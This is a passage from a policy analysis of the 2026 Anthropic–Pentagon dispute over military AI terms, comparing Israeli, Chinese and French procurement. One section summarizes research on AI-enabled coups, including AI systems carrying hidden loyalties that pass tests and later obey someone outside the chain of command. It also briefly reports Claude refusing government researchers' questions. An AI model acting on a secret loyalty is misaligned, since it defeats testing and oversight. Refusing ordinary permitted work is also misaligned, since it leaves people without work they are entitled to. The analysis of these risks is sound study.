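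Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the government in the D.C. case, objected that the ruling undervalued the department's need for certainty. He argues that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but that a supplier of critical AI creates an operational risk when it keeps control over lawful military uses (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). This is a good reason to replace the supplier, but it doesn't explain why an airline should also have to remove its chatbot.

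On September 3 Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* (2026) reported. Lin's ruling hadn't affected the FASCSA designation, so the statement was less defiant than it sounded.

### The D.C. Circuit's decision

On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld that designation 2–1 in case No. 26-1049. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

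The judges split over whether FASCSA requires hostile intent. Anthropic argued that the law's list, which begins with sabotage and malicious functions, must be about enemies. The majority disagreed. It read "manipulate" as "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", which implies no bad motive. What mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*", as quoted by CCIA. Henderson concluded from the same text, and from the law's history, that Congress had aimed at "nefarious actors" who work by deception. She warned that, on the majority's reading, a contractor that can and will enforce restrictions the department considers unreasonable is "not only a risk but a certainty".

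The wording gives each reading some support. A company could "extract data" without malice, which supports the majority's reading, but the other acts listed are plainly hostile. The ruling doesn't contradict Lin's reading of § 3252, because that law refers to an "adversary". The majority accepted that a bad motive might be necessary under that law, according to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

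The courts also treated the same incidents differently. The appeals court majority gave weight to Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at a government agency. Lin had described what seems to be the same incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The agency was using the commercial Claude, not the government version, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. The majority also cited Anthropic's objection to a possible military operation. In Lin's account, an unnamed executive talking with another company had questioned a use of Claude, and Amodei then assured the department that Anthropic had no objection. The appeals court was asking only whether Hegseth's concern was reasonable, and it gave him extra deference because the subject was national security.

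The two courts contradict each other most directly on free speech. The D.C. Circuit agreed that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech and was later harmed, but found no causal connection between the two. It held that the department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term. Hegseth's ultimatum supports this view, since he told Anthropic on February 24 that it could avoid the designation by signing. Lin's contrary view better explains why officials made the penalties so broad and published them before doing the paperwork. The department probably had both motives. The D.C. Circuit majority also rejected the due-process claim, because the department had notified Anthropic promptly and let it respond afterwards, and the Iran war made the matter urgent.

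The D.C. Circuit's explanation is more worrying for suppliers in general. A company can avoid the kind of retaliation Lin described by keeping quiet about a disagreement, but silence doesn't protect it from exclusion on the D.C. Circuit's grounds, because those grounds are the refusal itself. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer ask whether a logistics firm would become a supply-chain risk if it refused to send staff into a war zone without protection, or a cloud provider if it threatened to cut off service over unpaid bills.

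On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the legal questions were too narrow for the whole court (Foretek 2026). The court had not ruled by then. Such requests usually fail, though the dissent and the conflict with Lin's ruling may improve Anthropic's chances. The Ninth Circuit had paused the government's appeal of the March injunction in California to wait for the D.C. case, and that appeal was still open in October. Axios expected the government to appeal the August judgment too.

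While these rulings stand, the Defense Department can shut Anthropic out of its contracts and subcontracts but can't enforce the wider boycott. By mid-October the department hadn't posted a formal exclusion order in the government's contractor database, a step the law firm Steptoe considers necessary to apply the exclusion broadly. The firm also thinks the department may be exceeding its authority by suggesting that contractors can't use Claude on certain systems even outside their government work.

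The February orders clearly penalized refusal beyond the loss of the sale. The penalty that survived in court is milder but still exceeds what a private customer could impose. A bank that drops a software supplier can ask its own contractors to do the same, but it can't invoke a statute or label the supplier a national security risk.

### Billions at risk, and record growth

Anthropic's executives estimated under oath that the full ban would reduce revenue from defense contractors and other customers connected to the department by 50 to 100 percent, and reduce the company's total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars."

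Direct government sales are less than 1 percent of revenue, or less than $810 million a year even at October's rate, so they can't account for a loss of that size. Most of the loss would have had to come from private companies choosing Pentagon business over Claude, which means the estimate mainly measures the effect of Hegseth's boycott. The estimate is therefore consistent with Amodei's reassurance in March that most customers would be unaffected, because he was describing the narrower designation.

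The losses Anthropic documented before the injunction were much smaller. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with questions and doubts. One partner, which had been paying Anthropic several million dollars a year, switched to a rival's model for a Food and Drug Administration contract. Defense contractors began reviewing how much they relied on Claude, and several law firms warned clients to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic. This all happened within four weeks, too soon for most large contracts to expire.

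The government cited Anthropic's growth in the spring as evidence that the designation had done no real harm. Lin gave the argument little weight, because by then her injunction had suspended the most damaging measures. The growth is better evidence about the effect of exclusion under FASCSA, because the department was free to apply that law throughout and Anthropic still grew.

The harm from the wider ban would have depended partly on its timing. If "multiple billions" meant $3 billion, the loss would have been about 16 percent of a year's sales at March's annual rate of $19 billion, but less than 4 percent at October's $81 billion. That percentage would have fallen less for a company with slower growth.

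Refusal may even have brought Anthropic customers. In April the D.C. Circuit cited Amodei's remark to employees that the public saw them as "the heroes", and a trade article suggesting that the lost $200 million contract might be the best marketing money in Silicon Valley. But phone app downloads bring in little revenue compared with business contracts, and the powerful new models Anthropic released during the same months could explain its growth just as well.

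### Did the penalty frighten other companies?

OpenAI announced its deal hours after the penalties against Anthropic, but its talks had begun two days before Trump's post, so the penalties can't have prompted the talks. Hegseth's private threat on Tuesday might have, if OpenAI knew of it. OpenAI also had an ordinary commercial motive. TechSpot reported that documents filed in the lawsuit showed OpenAI and other rivals preparing to take over parts of Anthropic's government business.

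The eight companies that the department announced in May are a little better as evidence of whether fear made companies accept the terms, since they had two months to see what had happened to Anthropic. But several had supplied the military for years, and Hegseth had said in February that other vendors had never objected to his terms. If that was true, they had no objections that fear could have made them drop.

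The industry resisted more in court. Four trade associations filed TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), and ACT, which represents app developers, filed its own brief. Employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in their personal capacities. Former service secretaries, 149 former judges, the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute and a group of Catholic theologians also supported Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit's docket lists only one brief on the government's side, Thayer's.

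No rival AI developer appears by name among Anthropic's supporters on that docket, though private companies did file briefs in the California case. A company can object through a trade association without signing its own name. This would be useful to companies that feared the government, but also to companies that didn't want to help a competitor.

The associations said their members, many of them government contractors, had reported terminated contracts and frozen partnerships, and feared similar treatment without any findings or hearing. The associations had an interest in making the damage sound serious, but a contractor that had built Claude into a product for the military would have had to rebuild that product, whatever it thought of Anthropic's politics.

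Lin concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, presumably for other AI companies and defense contractors to notice. The legal test is whether a penalty would discourage a person of ordinary firmness, and the government didn't dispute that it would. Neither point shows that any particular company changed its mind. OpenAI obtained stricter wording on surveillance within days of Anthropic's punishment, and Anthropic kept its limits and continued to criticize the government.

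As of September, Anthropic was the only American company ever to have received such a designation, and one case can't settle the question. The other suppliers' contract drafts would be better evidence. If Google or xAI asked for exceptions before February 27 and dropped those requests soon afterwards, fear of the penalty would be a plausible explanation. If they never asked, the penalty probably changed little.

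Deterrence may also work mainly on companies much smaller than Anthropic. Anthropic could pay for two lawsuits at once and had help from dozens of outside groups. It got an injunction 17 days after suing, but was still excluded from defense work more than eight months after the designation. A startup that depended on one military contract could run out of money long before a court ruled in its favor, so its lawyers would probably advise it to accept the terms.

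## How do other states tie AI and cloud companies through purchasing?

The campaign against Anthropic combined a purchase with federal statutes and a presidential order, so it is hard to tell how much the Defense Department could have achieved as a customer alone. Other governments buy similar products under different laws. Israel used a tender to get two American cloud companies to accept broad limits on their control. China's military buys AI from more than a thousand suppliers, many of which the party-state could direct without buying anything. France has signed with a single domestic developer.

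### Israel's Nimbus contract

In 2021 Israel chose Google and Amazon to supply cloud computing and AI tools to its government, including the military. The contract, Project Nimbus, is worth a combined $1.2 billion over an initial seven years. An even split would give each company about $86 million a year, less than 0.1 percent of Amazon's 2024 cloud revenue.

Google expected much more than that, partly because winning the government's business was also a way into the Israeli market. Before bidding, it estimated that the data center it would build for Israel could bring in $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027, including revenue from private customers such as banks and the drugmaker Teva, according to internal reports described in The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025).

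Israel strengthened its position as a buyer by pooling demand. The Intercept's *Israeli Weapons Firms Required to Buy Cloud Services From Google and Amazon* (2024) describes an official list of organizations that must use the two winning bidders, Google and Amazon, if they buy cloud services. The list includes the Bank of Israel, the airports authority and two state-owned arms makers, Rafael and Israel Aerospace Industries. Any office that prefers another supplier needs an exemption from two government committees. The Intercept (2025) found from Amazon's financial data and emails that the company sold software to both arms makers in 2024 and 2025. The Pentagon's 2023 rule on cloud purchases is similar but covers only military organizations.

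Bidders for Israel's Project Nimbus contract couldn't negotiate its terms. In December 2020, Google lawyer Edward du Boulay warned executives that winning would mean accepting a "non negotiable contract" that the government could later change on its own. The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) also quotes Israeli documents under which only "Adjusted Terms of Service" apply, not the companies' usual terms. Israel's Finance Ministry keeps the adjusted terms confidential. The government may use any service in the suppliers' catalogs.

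Google says that Israeli ministries agree to follow its terms of service and acceptable use policy. Even if they do, Google may not have much control, because according to one of its internal reports, any conflict between its terms and the government's requirements would be resolved in the way most favorable to the customer.

The strictest reported term bars Google and Amazon from restricting Israel's use of their products, even if that use breaches their own terms or they later change their policies. A company that restricted use would face legal action and heavy financial penalties. Israel must still obey Israeli law, respect copyright and not resell the technology. An investigation by +972 Magazine, Local Call and The Guardian, republished by The Wire, reported these terms from leaked Finance Ministry documents that include a finalized version of the contract. The ban resembles the American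 "any lawful use" term, but the Israeli contract is harder to leave. OpenAI says it could end its Pentagon contract over a breach. When asked in 2021 whether Google could ever end service to Israel, a Finance Ministry lawyer replied that under the tender "the answer is no".

The leaked documents also describe a secret signal for telling Israel that a foreign court had ordered Google to hand over Israeli data and forbidden it to tell the customer. Within 24 hours of handing over the data, Google would have to pay Israel an amount based on the country's dialing code. The payment would be 1,000 shekels for the United States, whose code is 1, and 3,900 shekels for Italy, whose code is 39. If Google decided that even this signal would break the court's order, it would pay 100,000 shekels, about $30,000, which would reveal that a transfer took place but not to which country.

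Israeli officials recognized that their demands might conflict with American law and force the companies to choose which obligation to break. Google and Amazon deny evading legal orders, but neither answered when asked whether it had used the signal. Israel's Finance Ministry said the suggestion that Israel compels companies to break the law was baseless. If the documents are accurate, a foreign customer has given two of the Pentagon's main cloud suppliers a financial reason to defy American courts. A company with several powerful government customers is harder to bring into any one state's system, because those governments' demands can conflict.

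Under the contract, Google also agreed to set up a team of Israeli employees with security clearances. The team would receive information it couldn't share with the rest of Google and take part in drills with Israel's security agencies. At the time, Google's cloud business offered no other country such an arrangement. The company expected "very limited visibility" into how Israel used its services. A consultancy it hired, Business for Social Responsibility, recommended withholding AI tools from the Israeli military, but the contract gave Google little freedom to do so.

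Having two suppliers helped the buyer after the contract began. Engadget's *Google reportedly made sure Israel's military had access to its AI tools* summarizes documents obtained by *The Washington Post*. After the Hamas attacks of October 2023, a Google employee passed on the Defense Ministry's requests for more access to the company's AI tools and warned that the ministry might turn to Amazon instead. The ministry didn't need to threaten a penalty, because Google's staff feared losing business to a rival and argued the ministry's case for it.

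### Why Microsoft could cut off an Israeli unit

Microsoft lost the Nimbus tender but serves Israel's military under separate contracts. On August 6, 2025, *The Guardian* reported that the military was using Microsoft's cloud, Azure, to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls, collected through mass surveillance in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft announced a review nine days later. In September it disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's Defense Ministry. Press reports identify the unit as Unit 8200, which intercepts communications.

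Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, explained the decision to employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. The company's standard terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft examined its own financial statements, emails and other business records, without opening the customer's files, and found evidence supporting parts of the newspaper's account, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft continued other work, such as cybersecurity for Israel.

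The two arrangements involved the same customer, the same war and much of the same technology. Microsoft's contracts left its standard terms in force, and it used them to end service. Under the reported Nimbus terms, Google or Amazon would have breached the contract by doing the same. They reportedly beat Microsoft in the tender partly because they were willing to accept those terms. Contract wording can therefore determine whether a supplier can enforce its limits, and a government can require bidders to give up those limits to win.

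Google and Amazon might not have cut Israel off even under Microsoft's terms. Neither has publicly tried to suspend service, so nobody knows how a dispute over the ban on suspension would end. Microsoft was responding to a damaging news story, and it held the data in the Netherlands, where European law may have worried its lawyers. Companies that care more about limiting how customers use their products may also be less likely to bid under terms like those of Nimbus. If so, differences between the companies would explain some of the contracts' apparent effect.

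A supplier also has to know what its customer is doing. EFF, a digital-rights group, criticizes Microsoft for investigating only after a public leak, and Google and Amazon for not looking closely even then. A later leak, also first reported by *The Guardian*, concerned 3.5 million photographs that the Israeli military had moved to Amazon's cloud in early 2024 to run facial recognition on Palestinians. According to The Insider's *Израильская армия загрузила в облако Amazon 3,5 млн фотографий палестинцев*, the unit had already moved large amounts of data into an isolated zone of the cloud, which Amazon supplied under Nimbus. Amazon answered that it can't see what customers store, but Microsoft learned a good deal from its own billing and business records without seeing its customer's data.

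A supplier that cuts off service doesn't necessarily end the use it objected to. Intelligence sources told *The Guardian* that Israel planned to move the intercepted calls from Microsoft to Amazon. A single supplier's limits keep it from taking part and protect its reputation, but they have much less effect on a government that has already bought a replacement.

Israel won terms as permissive as those the Pentagon wanted without a supply-chain designation or any legal power over Google's and Amazon's American headquarters. It offered the companies a modest sum and the prospect of more. A buyer therefore doesn't need to provide much of a company's revenue to win such terms. Israel gained local data centers, a security-cleared team and freedom to use existing products, but no say over what the companies develop for everyone else.

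### Chinese military purchases

China's military, the People's Liberation Army, publishes some of its contract awards. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a study for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, covers 2,857 AI-related award notices from January 2023 to December 2024. The notices list 3,789 bidders, 1,560 of which won at least one contract. About three-quarters of the notices give a price, totaling $535.5 million, an average of roughly $256,000 each.

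The study looked more closely at the 338 organizations that won at least two contracts. Of these, 40 are state-owned companies, 55 are universities and research institutes, and 243 are companies that don't report any state ownership, which the study calls nontraditional vendors. The state-owned companies won $242.9 million, more than the other two groups together. The nontraditional vendors won the most contracts, 764, but these were worth $170,048 on average, compared with $747,340 for those won by state-owned companies. China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned maker of radars and other military electronics, won 90 contracts, while the most successful nontraditional vendor, the speech-recognition company iFlytek Digital, won 20.

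Nontraditional vendors won 61 percent of the contracts for which they were listed as bidders, and state-owned companies won 63 percent of theirs. The similar rates suggest real competition, though each notice lists only the three strongest bids, so the true rates are probably lower. State-owned companies are still protected from competition for most major weapons.

The dataset leaves out classified contracts. It relies on what companies disclose about their owners, and the researchers expect many of the nontraditional vendors to have hidden or informal links to the state. "AI-related" also covers drones, logistics systems and virtual reality as well as language models, so the figures don't measure how much the army spends on frontier AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025), by Datenna, a company that sells data on China, used a different definition and reached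 a very different count. It searched more than 850,000 procurement records since 2020 for two Chinese words meaning "smart" or "intelligent" and flagged 1,617 tenders.

Neither count can show whether purchasing gives the Chinese state control over its suppliers, because the state has many other ways to control them. It owns the largest suppliers, and a government ministry oversees seven universities with close military ties, which together won 114 of the contracts. Under a policy called military-civil fusion, the leadership encourages civilian companies to work with the armed forces, and registered military suppliers can receive subsidies. Chinese law also requires organizations to assist state intelligence work and companies to accommodate Communist Party branches, whether or not they sell anything to the army.

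Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker founded in 2016, shows how these ties overlap. Its founder had been a deputy director at a state aircraft design institute, and two regional governments invested heavily in it. It then sold the military a combat drone, one of the first known cases of a company outside state ownership supplying a complete weapons system. If Tengden changed a design at the army's request, the reason might be its military sales, its government investors, or its founder's ties to former colleagues. To isolate the effect of purchasing, researchers would need to compare Tengden with a similar company that had the same investors but no military contracts.

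The American worry is that purchasing will bring separate companies under state direction, but Chinese state-owned companies were under state direction long before the current reforms. Beijing opened military purchasing to outsiders partly to make a protected industry compete. Buying from private companies widened the group of suppliers in a system the party already controlled. A long list of private contractors in either country is not evidence of the same kind of control.

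### France and Mistral

France's agreement with Mistral, a French developer of language models, is closer to the American pilots. In March 2025, the military's AI agency, AMIAD, signed a protocol with the company that the French Ministry of the Armed Forces described as "en vue d'un rapprochement stratégique" (with a view to closer strategic ties). A three-year framework agreement followed on December 16, 2025, according to Army Recognition, and the ministry announced it on January 8.

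The French armed forces ministry's framework agreement with Mistral AI lets the armed forces and the ministry's other services use Mistral's models, software and services, with AMIAD in charge. It also covers associated public bodies, including the Atomic Energy Commission, the aerospace research office and the navy's hydrographic service. Marchandon (2026) reported for Reuters, in *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*, that Mistral's products will run on France's own infrastructure. It is unclear how much France will pay or whether Mistral kept any limits on military use.

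France spends far less on defense than the United States, but its defense ministry could still matter more to Mistral than the Pentagon does to OpenAI, because Mistral is far smaller. For a developer with €500 million in annual revenue, a €50 million military contract would make up 10 percent of the total. OpenAI would need about $5 billion from the Pentagon to reach the same share. The French ministry's approval might also help Mistral sell to other European governments, which would add to the ministry's influence without costing France anything.

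But France also needs Mistral. It chose the company partly to strengthen its "sovereign" capabilities, meaning ones that don't depend on foreign suppliers. If France insists on a French developer of capable general-purpose models, it has few alternatives and can't easily threaten to leave. A buyer's size alone is a poor guide to its leverage. Israel had less need for a domestic supplier and could make large American companies compete, which probably helped it get stricter terms.

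Running the models on French infrastructure lets the ministry control who has access, keep the records of use and avoid a sudden shutdown by Mistral. This makes France less dependent on the company after installation, but it doesn't let officials decide what Mistral builds next.

### The five tests applied abroad

These cases give mixed results on the tests set out at the beginning. On the last test, Israel differs from the United States because the reported Nimbus penalties apply only to a company that accepts the terms and then suspends service, while the Pentagon punished Anthropic for refusing new terms. Microsoft lost the Nimbus tender but kept its other Israeli contracts.

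| Test | Israel and Nimbus | China's military suppliers | France and Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| The companies depend on the buyer | No, judging by revenue | Varies widely; state ownership confuses the result | Possible, because the supplier is small |
| Rivals accept common terms | Yes, according to the documents | Unknown, since award data don't reveal the terms | Not applicable to a single supplier |
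| They work in shared facilities that the buyer controls | Partly: local clouds under Israeli law, which the companies run | Unknown | French infrastructure, but only one company |
| The buyer directs development | No sign beyond local facilities and staff | The army orders custom systems; wider direction may come from other state powers | No public evidence |
| Refusal costs more than the lost sale | Reportedly yes after signing; no known penalty for declining to bid | Possible through other state powers; award data can't show it | No public evidence |

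## Does buying from many companies spread power or gather it?

After Microsoft cut off an Israeli military unit over mass surveillance, Israel reportedly planned to move the unit's recordings to Amazon. Buying from several companies makes it harder for any one of them to stop a government. This tends to reassure people who distrust technology executives, but those more worried about presidents and generals see it as removing a limit on what such leaders can do.

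### Who should set the limits

American voters elect the president and Congress, but not the chief executive of an AI company. Three days before the government's ban on Anthropic, an opinion article in The Washington Times (2026) asked why a software engineer in San Francisco should have more say over a mission than generals or members of Congress. It noted that private firms had supplied radar, jet engines and GPS without getting a veto over their use. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, similarly said that nobody can put the military's rules and policies "in the hands of one private company" (quoted in Toh and Mullins, 2026, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*).

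The political scientist Amy Zegart objected that Anthropic's position gave one billionaire "an extraordinary say in our nation's defense". Henderson replied in *Should People Be Free To Deal with the Department of War?* that nobody elects recruits either. People who stay out of the Army because of how it might use them also have some say in national defense, and Henderson counts that freedom among the great benefits of a volunteer force. But one missing recruit makes little difference to the Army, whereas in February 2026 Claude was the only one of the four companies' models on the military's classified systems. With eight suppliers, a company that declines is much more like the recruit. Buying from many companies therefore answers much of the democratic objection without the government having to punish a company that says no.

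Castro (2026), in *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, treats the dispute as an ordinary disagreement over a purchase, in which the military decides what to buy, companies decide what to sell, and either side can walk away. He objects to the threats that accompanied it. Congress created the supply-chain designation and the Defense Production Act for real vulnerabilities and emergencies, and he thinks using them to impose terms a company has rejected turns purchasing into coercion.

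Some refusals also rest on what a company knows about its product. Anthropic argued that current AI isn't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, according to Her Campus' *Automized Killings*, and the Cato Institute criticized the Pentagon for assuming that AI can be trusted to choose targets and kill. A company that refuses on these grounds is making a technical judgment rather than overruling the military, like an aircraft maker that won't certify a wing for a heavy load. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance is harder to defend this way, because its models might do that job very well.

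The democratic argument applies only to lawful orders. Winning an election doesn't authorize anyone to break the law, and American soldiers must refuse plainly illegal orders. The argument also assumes that Congress and the public can see what the executive branch is doing. An official has a weaker claim to the voters' authority if neither they nor their representatives can find out what he has bought. Toh and Ayoub found that Congress and the public often lack even basic information about which types of AI the Pentagon is adopting and whether they work. The Pentagon has also sharply reduced its own testing of major weapons systems and its work on the risks to civilians. The Intercept had to sue to read the 2025 contracts.

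Schneier on Security's *Don’t Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* (2026) accepts that the Pentagon can reasonably demand products that meet its needs. But it doubts Anthropic's assumption that the governments of nominal democracies share a commitment to public wellbeing, peace and democratic control.

### Protection from a single supplier

A military that depends on one AI company is vulnerable if that company goes bankrupt or releases an update that makes its model worse at reading radar images. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) uses the term "supplier boundary control" for the danger that a vendor's policies, updates or withdrawal of service will narrow what a military can do in practice. It argues for systems that let the military replace the model.

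Toh and Mullins recall that the military also faced a withdrawal in 2018, when Google left Project Maven after thousands of its employees protested, and that Palantir took over the contract. They also warn that parts of the military are already locked in to a single vendor.

Federal News Network's *The Pentagon is rewriting how it buys AI* (2026), a commentary on the agreements for classified networks, describes them as an attempt to keep any one company from owning the whole system. Different companies would supply the connectivity, chips, models and large-scale deployment. The military can inspect an open model and test it for bias or compliance with the rules of engagement, which is harder with a closed one. However, according to the commentary, combining so many companies' products will be harder than buying a finished system from one.

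These are good reasons to have several suppliers. But the spare capacity that keeps a department supplied when one company fails also lets it bypass a company that refuses a request.

### Fewer people who must agree

Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and any of them can refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI could remove this check by replacing them. They are concerned with systems that surpass the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, and they said the AI of April 2025 was far less advanced than this.

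They describe three dangers. AI systems might openly put one leader's orders above everything else ("singular loyalty"). A company executive or a foreign agent might build a secret loyalty into a system, so that a military robot passes its tests and later obeys someone outside the chain of command. Or a few people might get exclusive access to AI much more capable than anyone else's and use it to plan a takeover.

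Very small forces have carried out coups. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out Ghana's coup of 1981. A few battalions can be enough if the rest of the army stays out. Mature democracies rarely have military coups, because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect one another to do the same. Machines that obey a single commander would follow orders regardless of what other soldiers might do.

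The paper treats purchasing as both a danger and a defense. A head of state or senior officer could abuse procurement to build a personal guard, and the paper cites projects of the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, as an example of purchases with less oversight. It recommends buying military AI from several independent providers, so that one compromised company can't take control of enough weapons for a coup. This protection fails if all the providers use the same developer's model to design or run their products. It can also fail if the military has several suppliers but mostly uses one. In one of the paper's scenarios, plotters need to hack only the best advice software because most military personnel use it.

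Buying from several providers mainly protects against secret loyalties introduced by a supplier, and does little if the threat comes from the customer. Four companies can each deliver drones with no hidden allegiance, and all four fleets may still obey the same commander. To prevent that, Davidson and colleagues propose that no one person should control enough military AI to stage a coup, and that the AI should refuse to break the law. They also want contracts that give both companies and governments real bargaining power, including a veto over especially dangerous projects.

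They observe that a government can't change a supplier's terms of service on its own. The dispute with Anthropic technically bore this out, because the department had to ask for new terms. But when Anthropic refused, the department turned to OpenAI and other suppliers. A company's veto over its own contract does little to restrain a buyer that can quickly sign with another supplier.

An "any lawful use" term wouldn't require a company to help with a coup, which is illegal. But Davidson and colleagues expect plotters to offer legal justifications, perhaps written with AI help, and some steps toward one-person rule may be legal. If the government's reading of the law settles every dispute, the supplier can't refuse in doubtful cases, where refusing might matter most.

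### Objections to the coup argument

In the comments on *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of the paper on the online forum LessWrong, one reader suggested that leaders might use the fear of a coup to justify installing allies at AI companies. Another replied that plotters are more likely to be betrayed than to end up in charge, so cooperating to prevent any coup is safer. The first reader's concern also applies to purchasing, because the paper asks governments to impose many of its safeguards through procurement terms, and an official planning to abuse AI could be the one writing those terms.

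Another objection is that preventing human coups might be a mistake if the alternative is an AI takeover. Suppose a human takeover would destroy 10 percent of the future's value and an AI takeover nearly all of it. A human takeover that prevented an AI one would then do less expected harm if the chance of an AI takeover were above about 10 percent. A defender of the paper replied that a human coup would mostly replace futures in which nobody took over. The defender reasoned that an AI that seized a country and handed power to the plotter was probably already under control, so an AI takeover was unlikely anyway. Neither side can test these guesses, and they are of little help in deciding how many companies the Army should buy software from.

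The size of the danger is also very uncertain. The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, a podcast episode with Davidson, gives a 10 percent chance of an AI-enabled coup over the next 30 years, but nobody can calculate such a number from past cases. Spreading AI development among several companies also has drawbacks. Davidson and colleagues concede that a single central project could reduce racing between developers and make models harder to steal, though they still advise against one unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

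### Four substitutes or four layers

A simple calculation, using invented probabilities, illustrates why counting suppliers can mislead. Suppose an official wants to use AI to unlawfully track the judges hearing a case against the president. Each company he asks would refuse with probability 0.5, independently of the others.

If the official needs just one of four model developers, he fails only if all four refuse. If each independently has a 50 percent chance of refusing, the chance that all four refuse is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625, or about 6 percent. The other 94 percent of the time, at least one agrees, and he can find it by asking each in turn.

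Suppose instead that he needs a chipmaker, a cloud host, a model developer and an integrator, and that none of them has a substitute. He succeeds only if all four agree, which happens 6 percent of the time.

If each of n companies refuses an official's request with probability q, the request fails with probability qⁿ when any one company is enough, and 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ when all of them are needed. Adding companies therefore makes the official's task easier if they are substitutes, but harder if each supplies a necessary layer.

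Fear of being excluded from defense work, as Anthropic was, lowers q, the chance that a company refuses a request. If q falls from 50 to 10 percent, the chance that four companies that can substitute for one another all refuse falls to one in 10,000. If the request instead needs all four companies because each supplies a necessary layer, there is still a 34 percent chance that at least one refuses and stops it.

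Shared contract terms make the companies' decisions less independent. If all four have signed the same clause and their lawyers read it the same way, they are effectively making one decision.

| Chance that each company refuses | How they decide | Request fails if any one company will do | Request fails if all four are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Independently | 6% | 94% |
| 50% | All alike | 50% | 50% |
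| 10% | Independently | 0.01% | 34% |
| 10% | All alike | 10% | 10% |

When companies act alike, separate layers offer less protection, but substitute suppliers offer more, because the official can no longer shop around. Uniform terms are therefore most dangerous when the buyer writes them, since they will probably push every company toward agreeing to its requests. If every supplier had adopted OpenAI's limits, those limits would have been much harder to get around than Anthropic's were.

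So far, actual refusals have looked more like the case with substitutes. Palantir replaced Google in 2018. Strover (2026) writes in *The Anthropic-Pentagon Standoff and the Limits of Corporate Ethics* that Anthropic's opportunity "migrated to OpenAI" in 2026, and that OpenAI's lead robotics researcher later quit over the contract. Her departure didn't stop the contract. These companies and people weren't necessarily refusing something illegal, but the military found a way to continue each time.

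Refusing a request can expose it even if someone else carries it out. Davidson and colleagues mention the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973 as a case of officials refusing to comply. President Richard Nixon's attorney general and then the deputy attorney general left office rather than fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The next official in line fired him, but the resignations caused a public outcry, and Nixon resigned the following year.

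In the example with four substitutes, the first company the official asks refuses half the time, so half the time someone who objects knows about the plan. Secrecy can make that knowledge useless, because cleared employees can't tell the public what they turned down and may not know whom else to tell. The paper proposes having AI systems alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup. On a classified network, those people would need clearances and enough independence from the official to act on the warning.

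### Separate owners for chips, clouds and models

A government could try to increase the number of companies able to refuse its requests by preventing any one company from owning several layers. Davidson and colleagues support this idea, which they call "vertical disintegration". They would discourage AI companies from designing their own chips, and encourage firms that specialize in adapting models or selling access to them. They mention the idea only briefly and don't estimate how much protection it would give. If we use the same invented assumption that each company independently has a 50 percent chance of refusing, the effect depends heavily on whether each layer has substitute suppliers.

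| Arrangement | Chance that the request fails |
|---|---|
| One company owns all four layers and has no rival | 50% |
| Four companies own one layer each and have no rivals | 94% |
| Four rivals each own all four layers | 6% |
| Each layer has four rivals, all under separate ownership, and any combination works | 23% |

When no layer has a substitute, separating the owners raises the chance of stopping the request from 50 to 94 percent. When every layer has four suppliers, separating the owners raises it only from 6 to 23 percent, because the official gets past any given layer 94 percent of the time and past all four layers 77 percent of the time. If one layer has a single supplier and the others still have four each, the chance of stopping the request rises from 23 to 59 percent.

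A rule on separate ownership would therefore help most where a layer is hard to replace and its owner is able and willing to refuse. Few of the layers the military uses meet both conditions. Anthropic's Claude already reached classified users through two other companies, Amazon and Palantir. Of the three companies, only Anthropic publicly refused the department's terms, and the department replaced Claude while keeping Palantir's platform.

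Palantir is probably the hardest of the three to replace. Toh and Mullins note that it owns the Maven Smart System even though taxpayers paid for its development. But it depends on government sales much more than a frontier developer does, so it has more to lose by refusing. A cloud host would lose less by refusing, but the department has four of them. A chipmaker may be hard to replace, but it can only withhold future shipments, since it can't take back chips already in a government data center.

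Google owns the chips, the cloud and the model, the three layers that such a rule would separate. Splitting it up would create three owners, each of which could refuse the military. That would matter a good deal if the military had to use Google's system, but very little while it can run OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud.

Rules that make data and software portable protect the buyer from lock-in, but they also make each host easier to replace, so a host's refusal has less effect. The department's next cloud contract includes a portability requirement. An antitrust official who wants suppliers to compete and a civil-liberties lawyer who wants suppliers to be able to block abuses may disagree about it.

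### What the calculation leaves out

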